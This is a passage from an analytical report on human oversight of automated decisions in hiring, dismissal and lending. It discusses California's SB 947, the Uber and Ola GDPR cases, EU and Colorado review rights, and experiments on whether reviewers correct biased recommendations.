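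When McNerney introduced the bill, the senator's office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The June version required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), but the final text does not.

Whether a reviewer can catch an unfair flag by reading the log depends on why the flag is unfair. Suppose software flags 100 machine operators for low output, and 30 of the flags are unfair. In 10 cases, the software counted lunch breaks as idle time. In the other 20, the log is accurate but doesn't show that the operator was waiting for a delivery of parts. A reviewer who reads the log carefully will clear the first 10 operators. The log supports the other 90 flags, so the employer can say that a person confirmed them, even though 20 are unfair. A reviewer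 who also asked the operators, and checked their answers with the stores department, could clear all 30.

The ban on using incomplete or misleading output applies once the reviewer has concluded that something is missing. A reviewer who reads only the log has no reason to conclude that, so the ban doesn't close this gap. The objection therefore holds against an employer that does the minimum. Even that employer must check the data underlying the flag, which is better than clicking "confirm".

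The Act also doesn't require anyone to speak to the employee before the decision. The notice arrives with the warning or dismissal, so the person most likely to know about the missing parts may only hear of the problem after the decision has been made.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

A Dutch court gave much more weight to whether anyone had spoken to the worker. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked GDPR cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

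*Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Under Uber's protocols, they had to analyse facts and circumstances beyond what the software provided. As described, this process goes further than SB 947 requires.

The court wanted evidence that the team had worked that way. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. It held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which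 made real human involvement plausible.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023), in a summary by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its risk team examined cases, which doesn't prove that the team never did. The court didn't make an interview compulsory. But Article 22 protects factory and bank staff as well as drivers, and an employer with no evidence of a conversation or any other sign that a reviewer influenced the decision would be in much the same position as Uber.

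The drivers also wanted to know how the algorithms worked, including a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Uber and Ola refused, citing trade secrets. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely rejected this argument and required the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and the approximate weight of each. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that a lower court later penalised Uber for failing to comply in the case of two drivers.

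Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions, because software can also be crucial when a person makes the final decision. Under the court's reading, an employee whose supervisor carefully reviewed a warning has a weaker right to learn how the software works than one whose supervisor only clicked a button. Austria's data protection authority has read the same provision more broadly.

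### Other protections in Europe

The EU has since given drivers like these stronger protection. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers systems that "take or support" decisions about people who work through digital platforms, so a platform can't avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive doesn't cover the staff of an ordinary bank or factory, even if their employer uses similar software.

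Those employees depend more on national employment law, which often requires some human contact whatever software the employer uses. In Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. The tribunal will consider whether the employer investigated, held a meeting and offered an appeal, which are steps set out in the code of practice from Acas, the public conciliation service. An employer that dismissed someone after an automated flag without taking these steps would probably lose.

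German factories often have a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer also needs the council's approval for guidelines on selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, including guidelines drawn up with AI. The council can therefore negotiate over what the software measures and insist, for example, that a supervisor speak to the employee before any warning goes out.

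The employer must also give the council its reasons before every dismissal and hear the council's view. A dismissal without this step is void, though the employer can go ahead over the council's objection. The council's members work in the plant and don't answer to the manager who wants the dismissal, so they may know about the broken conveyor and have less reason to keep quiet about it.

Some evidence suggests that such negotiations needn't reduce productivity much. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an experiment in three German manufacturing firms, in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed changes to a simulated management system. They agreed on a design that they believed kept the productivity gains and improved job quality. The experiment didn't test dismissals.

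Spain's 2021 national collective agreement for banks gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows it. Employees who disagree with a decision based only on an algorithm can ask for someone designated by the bank to step in. Banks must also tell employee representatives when they use AI to make personnel decisions without human intervention. These rights depend on the software acting alone, so a bank that adds a human reviewer to each decision can argue that they no longer apply, much as Uber did with its risk team.

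## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a wrong or biased recommendation

Records from lenders and employers can't show what a reviewer would have done with different advice. In an experiment, researchers can choose the advice, and sometimes they also know the right answer for every applicant, including those who are rejected. But the stakes are usually much lower than in real decisions.

Reviewers can fail in at least three ways. They may not notice that a recommendation is wrong, they may doubt it but follow it anyway, or they may overrule a good recommendation because they prefer a different kind of applicant or overestimate their own judgement. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse.

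### Building a test for bankers and recruiters

The experiment most directly relevant to banks is reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested whether professionals in banking and human resources would correct a model that took gender and nationality into account.

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy in February 2023. For the hiring test, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers. They got 61 sums right on average, ranging from 18 to 120. For the lending test, each applicant imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, which an investment would turn into 300, and decided how much, if any, to give back. On average they returned 108 points.

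The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to correct for both statistically, but couldn't get satisfactory results for both at once. The "fair" models were fair only in that they didn't use those two characteristics, and they still favoured applicants under 35.

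The generic models were about 92% accurate and the fair ones about 85%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a final test. The professionals later chose among the same 528 people, so the advice they received was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals worked without a model, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. All saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with a model also saw its grades, from double minus to double plus, for each characteristic and overall.

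The researchers warned the generic group that its model used gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that its model minimised the influence of both. Everyone was free to disregard the grades.

Recruiters earned four points for each sum their chosen applicant solved correctly and paid a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever the applicant repaid. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, so a recruiter who hired someone with 60 correct sums made about €6.

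### Did they follow the advice?

The Centre has described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that reviewers largely ignored the advice. Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the model was fair.

Both descriptions fit the data. The conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the overall grades were two steps apart. Choosing at random would give 50%, and always following the advice would give 100%. The professionals therefore gave the advice little weight, and equally little whether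 it came from the fair or the generic model. The 2025 summary compares the two models with each other and doesn't mean that people usually followed either.

Ignoring the advice cost them money.

| | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters: correct sums by the people they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recruiters: correct sums if they had followed the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
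| Bankers: points repaid by the people they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: points repaid if they had followed the advice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals without a model did no better than random choice, and having a model didn't help. But a recruiter who always followed the generic model would have earned only about 84 cents more, and a banker only about 43 cents more.

### Gender and nationality

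Without a model, the professionals slightly favoured women. Gaudeul and colleagues' estimates imply that the professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared when they received the fair model's advice. A preference of four percentage points is small enough that even advice people mostly ignore can cancel it.

The generic model graded men higher and shifted choices towards men, but the two accounts disagree about by how much. The conference paper describes the overall result as discrimination against women, while the full report describes it as less discrimination against men, with a reversal among male professionals.

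The results for nationality were different. Without a model, German professionals were estimated to choose an Italian over an otherwise similar German in about 44% of pairs, and Italian professionals in about 51%. The generic model, which graded Germans higher, made both groups less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without a model. The fair model did not change the German professionals' bias. It gave no grade for nationality, but they could still see each applicant's nationality on the screen.

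The researchers also worried that a fair model might help a biased reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would get 7 units of work done and a man would get 6 done, but the manager hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 units better. Without a model, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. An accurate model would show the true values, and the manager would hire the man. The experiment found no sign of this effect, since professionals' stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had either model or none.

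This also qualifies the researchers' conclusion that professionals overruled the fair model to suit their own preferences. The professionals' preferences affected their choices, but apparently no more than they would have without a model.

### Company first

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, seven of whom also joined group discussions. Several said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their employer's strategy, and they generally put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their employer had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

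Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, and the larger group answered a related question differently. The 1,411 professionals were asked whether they had cared more about picking good performers or giving everyone a fair chance, and on average they rated the two about equally. However, they were playing a game without instructions from an employer. Given the interviews, a bank's own staff might be less willing to challenge a model than people who answer only for themselves.

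### How far a game can stand in for a bank

The experiment's strengths are that the reviewers were professionals, the applicants were real people, and everyone's earnings depended on the choices. It also avoided the selective labels problem, because the researchers knew how all 528 applicants had performed.

The study is still weak evidence about how often a bank's underwriters would catch an error. Borrowers in the game had no contract and no credit history to protect, so repayment measured generosity as much as ability to pay. The professionals couldn't ask for a payslip or speak to the applicant. Those interviewed objected to the choice of characteristics, since income is little help in judging a job applicant and education is little help in judging a borrower. An underwriter with information the model lacks might overrule it more successfully, as some of the loan officers in earlier sections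 did.

The game provides better evidence about warnings. The professionals knew what the generic model used, saw how it had graded each characteristic and could reject its advice. The EU's AI Act requires similar conditions for human oversight. In the game, these conditions didn't lead people to treat a discriminatory model more cautiously than a fair one.

### When the applicants are equally good

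An American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much stronger deference. Its 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, including industrial production manager and textile presser. They had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally well qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard answers from participants who weren't paying attention.

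The recommendations were simulated. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three language models had favoured white applicants when ranking CVs, about three times in four on average. The researchers also reversed this bias and tested extreme versions in which the software recommended only one group. Participants had to choose three people, so most chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that most of the people chosen were white.

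| Whom the software recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Usually non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, the researchers couldn't detect a difference between participants' choices and the software's. Participants resisted the bias only when it was extreme, and then only a little.

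However, the four applicants were equally good and the rules forced participants to leave one out, so they could follow the software without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment therefore shows that biased software can determine which of several equally good applicants is left out, but not that it would lead people to accept a worse one. Such ties matter in practice because a recruiter may have far more suitable applicants than interview places.

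In the Centre's experiment, by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals had preferences of their own and chose between applicants who differed visibly, after a warning about the generic model. Wilson's participants were members of the public, most with little or no experience of hiring, who had to break a tie with little time and no warning. These differences may have affected the results, but there are too many of them to show which mattered most.

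### Can a tool be too good?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, examined whether recruiters pay less attention when their software is better. The argument starts from the effort that checking takes. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application takes effort equivalent to 0.2 and always finds the right answer. If the software has a 70% chance of being right, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.3, so the recruiter checks and gets every case right. If better software has an 85% chance of being right, checking adds only 0.15, so the recruiter stops checking and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

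Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested respondents' mathematics, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no recommendation tool. Others had one that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

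Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool followed it more often than those with the 75% accurate tool, and spent less time on each application. They also did slightly worse on a measure that combined their decisions with their confidence. The paper concludes that people can perform better with a less accurate tool.

The yes-or-no decisions point to a different conclusion. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point difference between the tools could easily be due to chance. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better tool, about 11 points more than they achieved with it.

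To lose that much accuracy, the reviewers must have overruled the better tool in at least 11 of every 100 cases. They would have been more accurate if they had approved all of its recommendations. With the weaker tool, they corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

The theory fails here because it assumes that a check finds the right answer. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so a closer look at the CV gave them little reason to disagree with a tool that was right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that perfect checking is a simplification. The theory may still hold where a check is nearly conclusive, as when a reviewer can ask a machinist whether the machine was broken.

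Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker tool but worse with the two more accurate tools, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. An employer that gives its best software to its most senior recruiters may therefore find that they overrule it too often.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions said the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". If the wording made recruiters careless, a company could describe a good tool more soberly instead of buying a worse one. The experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of accuracy, because nobody received the better tool with the weaker tool's description.

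### Helping reviewers notice errors

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers what is wrong with the software. In the Centre's experiment, such a warning didn't make reviewers more cautious about the generic model, and afterwards they didn't rate it as less fair than the other one. Some may have forgotten the warning, and others may have thought that using gender and nationality was acceptable in a game about adding numbers.

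A bias can also be impossible to notice in a single case. Suppose two white and two Black applicants are equally good, and software recommends two of the four. If it chose at random, it would still recommend both white applicants one time in six, so a recruiter who sees one such list has no reason to object. Random choice would produce four such lists in a row only about once in 1,300 tries, but a different recruiter may have seen each list. An analyst who looks at all the recommendations together could find the problem much more easily than any of the recruiters.

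Training has a weak record of helping reviewers catch wrong or biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues, however, had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs. The test used words and pictures to measure how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking it first appeared to make people about 13 percentage points more likely to choose applicants who went against a racial stereotype.

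None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the figure could be due to chance. The apparent effect also concerned stereotypes about jobs in general. The researchers didn't find that people who had taken the test were any better at resisting biased software, as a reviewer would need to be.

Feedback seems more promising because it lets reviewers learn where a tool fails. Dell'Acqua's recruiters began with 12 practice applications, using their tool on eight, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Every group received this practice, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Even after the practice, recruiters with the better tool didn't leave most of its recommendations alone.

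An employer could go further and plant errors by taking old cases with known outcomes, attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them and mixing them into a reviewer's normal work. If a tool is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees only about one real error in 50 cases. Adding three planted errors to every 50 real cases would raise that to about four in 53, giving the reviewer more reason to stay alert. The employer would also learn how many planted errors each reviewer caught.

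None of these experiments tested planted errors. A lender could plant a wrong refusal by taking a good borrower from its records and labelling the application as a refusal. A likely weakness of this method is that staff learn to spot only the kinds of mistakes managers think to plant.

### Helping reviewers act on their doubts

In Wilson's experiment, participants who called the recommendations poor still followed extreme ones. For high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white applicants when the software recommended only non-white ones. The researchers asked for these opinions at the end, so some participants may have formed them after making their choices. The analysis was also exploratory, meant to find patterns to test later.

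Reviewers may follow biased recommendations partly because they don't feel responsible for the result. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, which found that people don't necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. They may see the algorithm as an authority and blame it instead of themselves. The interviews suggest that some bank staff would blame their employer.

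If so, making reviewers answer for the result should help, but these experiments provide little evidence on that. Gaudeul's professionals and Dell'Acqua's recruiters earned more for better choices and still made poor use of good advice, but neither experiment had an unpaid comparison group. In Gaudeul's experiment, the reward for following the advice was less than a euro. There is also reason for caution from real work, because officers at the Chinese lender seemed to trust the software less after the lender started judging them partly on defaults.

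Rewarding reviewers for accuracy also does not reduce discrimination when discriminating is profitable. Gaudeul's generic model gave the more profitable advice, so a professional who cared only about the bonus should have followed it. An employer that wants reviewers to resist such advice has to judge them on fairness as well, and tell them clearly whether accuracy or fairness comes first.

Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the software's. To defer to the software, they then have to change an answer they have already given. The microloan evaluators described earlier worked in this order and did well, though the order was only one feature of that experiment.

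*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting a model's predictions to members of the public, who had to predict loan defaults and the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial. Some versions improved people's predictions. But in every version, participants misjudged their own accuracy and the model's, and didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. They also showed bias in how they used it.

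### Stopping reviewers from spoiling good advice

Having reviewers decide before they see the software's recommendation has a drawback if they become attached to their first answer. Suppose a recruiter is right 72% of the time and the software 85%, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and they make mistakes independently. They will disagree in about 35% of cases, and the software will be right in 69% of those. A recruiter who always sticks to the first answer gains nothing from the software. Recording the first answer helps detect when recruiters defer to the software, but a recruiter with no additional information should usually accept the software's answer when they disagree.

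Gaudeul's professionals mostly ignored the software's advice, even though every recommendation came with an explanation: the separate grades for age, education and so on. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether explanations help reviewers recognise good advice.

The explanations may even have put some of the professionals off. This kind of model can account for how characteristics combine, for example how someone's age affects what their income means, but several interviewees doubted that it could. The method that produced the grades had simplified the model's reasoning into a list of separate pluses and minuses, and the professionals took that list to be the model's full reasoning.

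Other research on explanations is mixed too. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. One of the studies found explanations more valuable for difficult tasks. In the microloan experiments, the effect depended on how much else the evaluators knew about the applicant.

Hiding the relevant characteristic is a more direct remedy for a reviewer's own prejudice than explaining the model, which doesn't address that prejudice. The German professionals could favour Germans over Italians because the screen showed each applicant's nationality, and Gaudeul's team didn't test a version without it. Even when a characteristic is hidden, reviewers can infer it from a name, a school or a previous employer. Recruiters at the Danish job site contacted fewer women although the search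 results showed neither names nor genders.

The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, and also suggest that employers review overruled recommendations for signs of bias. The experiment did not test any of these proposals. A sensible rule might allow a reviewer to overrule the software only by recording a fact it didn't have, such as a new job or a broken machine, and not just a preference for another candidate. A biased reviewer could still look for such facts only when the software recommends someone they dislike, so the employer would also have to compare how often each reviewer overrules the software for men and women, or for Germans and Italians.

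## Review on request after a refusal

Suppose a machinist applies online for an €8,000 car loan. As in the earlier example, a stranger's unpaid debts in the machinist's credit file produce a score of 300, and the lender refuses within seconds without an underwriter seeing the application. The refusal will stand unless the machinist asks for a person to review it and the lender is obliged to grant the request.

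Before that can happen, the machinist has to find out that software was involved and learn enough about the reasons to suspect a mistake. The request then has to reach someone who can change the result. European and American laws differ at each of these steps.

| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Someone affected by a solely automated decision | A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Someone with an adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Someone about whom software decided without real human involvement |
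| Who reviews | A person acting for the company | A person at the lender | A trained person with authority to change the decision | A person with authority to overturn the decision |
| Deadline | One month, or up to three for complex requests | None in the directive | 45 days | 45 days, which the company can extend |
| Main exceptions | Decisions under a national law with its own safeguards | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | Review that isn't commercially reasonable; fraud checks | Companies that offer an opt-out instead; some hiring tools |

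### Finding out about the right

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires lenders to tell applicants about a refusal without delay. If the lender assessed the applicant automatically, it must mention this when it reports the refusal, along with the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Colorado law requires companies to give two notices. They must first disclose that they use software for lending and hiring decisions, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, they must also give a notice that describes the decision and the software's role in plain language and explains how to ask for a review.

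California's notice about opting out comes when or before the business collects an applicant's information, according to Zweifel-Keegan. It therefore reaches everyone who applies, including people who will be approved and have little reason to read it. An applicant who is refused and wants to read about appeals may have to go back and find the notice.

In Colorado, a much worse price can count as an adverse outcome, as a refusal does, if it is reasonably likely to limit someone's access to a loan. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also cover decisions about existing accounts, so borrowers may be able to ask for a review if their overdue debt is sent to a collector based on a program's recommendation.

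However, the statute excludes fraud prevention, including identity checks. If the software had refused the machinist because an address didn't match, the lender could argue that it owed neither the second notice nor a review. One reason for the exclusion is that a detailed explanation could help fraudsters. But fraud software makes mistakes too, and an honest applicant would struggle to guess what had gone wrong.

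### Reasons an applicant can use

A request for review is more likely to succeed if the applicant can say what is wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European case on this, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked the agency how it had reached its result, and the agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

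The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. The Court suggested that an agency could show how far different data would have changed the result. The machinist might learn, for example, that the score would have been 640 without two unpaid debts, and would then know what to dispute.

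The Court connected this to Article 22(3), since people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it. It also limited the trade-secret defence. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company was fined for not adequately explaining the refusals when the customers asked. A lender can therefore be fined for failing to explain a refusal even if the law allows it to automate the decision.

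In its draft rules of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) treated a reference to a company's "internal standards or policies" as too vague an explanation for a refusal, but accepted a statement that the reasons were the applicant's credit score and length of employment. A company that relied on a score would have had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. For an ordinary loan refusal, a lender could have given the reasons that federal law already requires, as long as it added instructions for getting more information and requesting a review. The state has since revised the rules, and the adopted wording may differ.

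"Credit score" is a specific reason, but it wouldn't help the machinist much, because the low score is the result of the mistake and the machinist needs to know about the debts. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, illustrates this with a job applicant. An employer that says it considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If it says it counted four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. An applicant whose CV the software had misread would probably notice the error straight away.

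Some refusals rest on correct data. Suppose the machinist's file is accurate, but last year's income was low because of parental leave. Colorado's statute lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The machinist therefore has nothing to correct and needs a person who will consider the parental leave, which the data don't show.

### Decisions that software only helped to make

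Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights don't apply if an underwriter was meaningfully involved, although the SCHUFA ruling may still give the applicant rights against the agency that produced the credit score.

The Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for borrowers. Its right to request a review applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. If software scores the machinist and an underwriter then reads the file and refuses, the machinist can still ask for an explanation, present their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

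The directive covers car makers' finance companies as well as banks. It doesn't cover a business that buys steel on 60 days' credit, because the business isn't a consumer. It also doesn't cover job applicants or employees. A rejected applicant for a factory job has to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated, which is hard from outside the company.

A borrower's rights under the directive also depend on national law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt these laws, which were to apply a year later. In a country that misses the deadline, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender. The GDPR applies everywhere in the EU without a national law.

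Even where the directive is fully in force, the reviewer may approve a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A letter from the machinist's employer confirming a return to full pay would help, because it bears on repayment.

### What the reviewer has to do

Under the European guidelines described earlier, the data a reviewer considers should include anything the applicant adds. Colorado puts its requirements in the statute. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

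- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it

An employee who reopens the machinist's file, sees the score of 300 and confirms the refusal would fail this test. If the employee instead obtains the record of the unpaid debts and notices a different date of birth, the review would meet the statute's requirement. The August draft added that the reviewer should be independent when feasible and know the subject, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

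The ban on defaulting to the output is aimed at automation bias, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer who agrees with the software after careful thought and one who agrees out of habit can both write "refusal confirmed". Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. These would help tell the two apart, though a reviewer could copy the same paragraph into every file.

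Staney also reports that, under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. This stops a company from answering requests with a second program. The reviewer also has to read the evidence without an AI-written summary, which might repeat the first program's mistake.

The ban has two possible drawbacks. First, the usual way to fix a data error is to correct the file and run the scoring model again, and it is unclear whether the quoted phrase counts that as assistance. Second, reviewers may do worse without help. In the experiment with professional recruiters described earlier, people working from the file alone were right less often than a good tool. If an applicant asks for another look and offers nothing new, an unaided reviewer could easily turn a right refusal into a wrong approval. The ban does less harm when the applicant brings new evidence, because the model's score didn't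 reflect that evidence.

### When a company can decline

Colorado requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute doesn't define the phrase. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. According to MultiState, the August draft presumed a review was required if the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. A refused car loan probably wouldn't meet that description, even if the applicant needs the car to get to work.

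The strength of the right to review depends largely on whether "commercially reasonable" means affordable or profitable. If a lender can refuse any review that costs more than it earns, the right will be weakest for small loans, where lenders already have the least reason to employ underwriters.

Reviewing refusals only on request should be more profitable than reviewing every refusal, because people who ask are more likely to have been wrongly refused. In the earlier small-loan example, the lender lost £12 per review when 10% of the refusals were wrong. If 30% of the people who asked had been wrongly refused, and the reviewer was equally skilled, the lender would gain about £14 per review. A lender can't know that reviews are unaffordable without counting how many of its reviewed refusals were wrong.

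### Forty-five days

Under Colorado's adopted rules, a company has to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Staney adds that the company has 15 days to provide more information about the decision if someone asks for it. According to the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the response times in the August draft were aligned with California's. Lenders and employers that operate in both states can therefore use one timetable.

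A borrower can often wait that long, although the car may have been sold. The employer has up to 30 days to send the notice and 45 more to complete the review, so a job applicant may get the answer 75 days after the rejection, even after replying to the notice the same day. By then someone else will probably have started work, which can make the review pointless. MultiState reports that the August draft required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. That would help someone facing dismissal, but an employer is unlikely to hold a vacancy open for every applicant who might request a review.

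Reviewing a job rejection is also harder than reviewing a loan refusal. A lender can approve the machinist without refusing anyone else, but if a recruiter decides that the applicant ranked 90th should have been interviewed, there may be no interview place left. The statute gives people "reconsideration" of the decision but doesn't specify what an employer owes to someone who deserved a job that is no longer available.

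### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

Zweifel-Keegan explains that in California, a company whose software makes significant decisions without enough human involvement can choose between letting people opt out beforehand and letting them appeal afterwards. People who opt out go through another process, while appeals go to a person with authority to overturn the decision. For banks, this choice, like the rest of these rules, matters mostly in hiring.

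An opt-out and an appeal help different people. An opt-out suits someone who knows in advance that the software will put them at a disadvantage, such as an applicant with a stammer who faces an automated video interview. An applicant who doesn't know that the software will misread their CV has no reason to opt out. An appeal comes after the result, when the applicant knows that something may have gone wrong.

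Companies will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs, because appeals come only from people the software turned down, while everyone who opts out needs a second process, including people the software would have accepted. Applicants might also worry, perhaps rightly, that opting out will slow the decision or make them look difficult.

Companies don't have to offer either arrangement for some hiring tools. The exception covers software that a company uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform when making an admission, acceptance or hiring decision, provided that the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A score predicting how well applicants would perform as maintenance technicians could well qualify. Many employers would describe their tools this way, so the exception may cover much of the automated hiring that the rules would otherwise apply to.

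A rejected applicant also can't easily challenge an employer that claims the exception. The applicant would need evidence that the tool doesn't work or that it discriminates, and the employer or its supplier holds that evidence. An applicant who could prove unlawful discrimination would already have a stronger claim than a request for an appeal.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but a company that ignores requests for review in the first weeks is unlikely to be penalized. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the state's earlier AI law before the legislature replaced it, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general joined them in asking the court to suspend the deadlines.

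*Minute Order*, by the federal magistrate judge (Chung, 2026), then barred the attorney general from enforcing the law or opening an investigation. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the present law. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make that request. If the 28 days run from the adoption on 19 November, the request is due by 17 December.

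The order postpones enforcement and also protects companies from action over anything they do before the pause ends. If a lender ignores the machinist's request in January and the court rules in March, the attorney general can't later penalise the lender for ignoring it.

After the pause, the machinist will still depend on the attorney general to enforce the law. The attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in the budget year ending in mid-2027, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department can't investigate many individual complaints.

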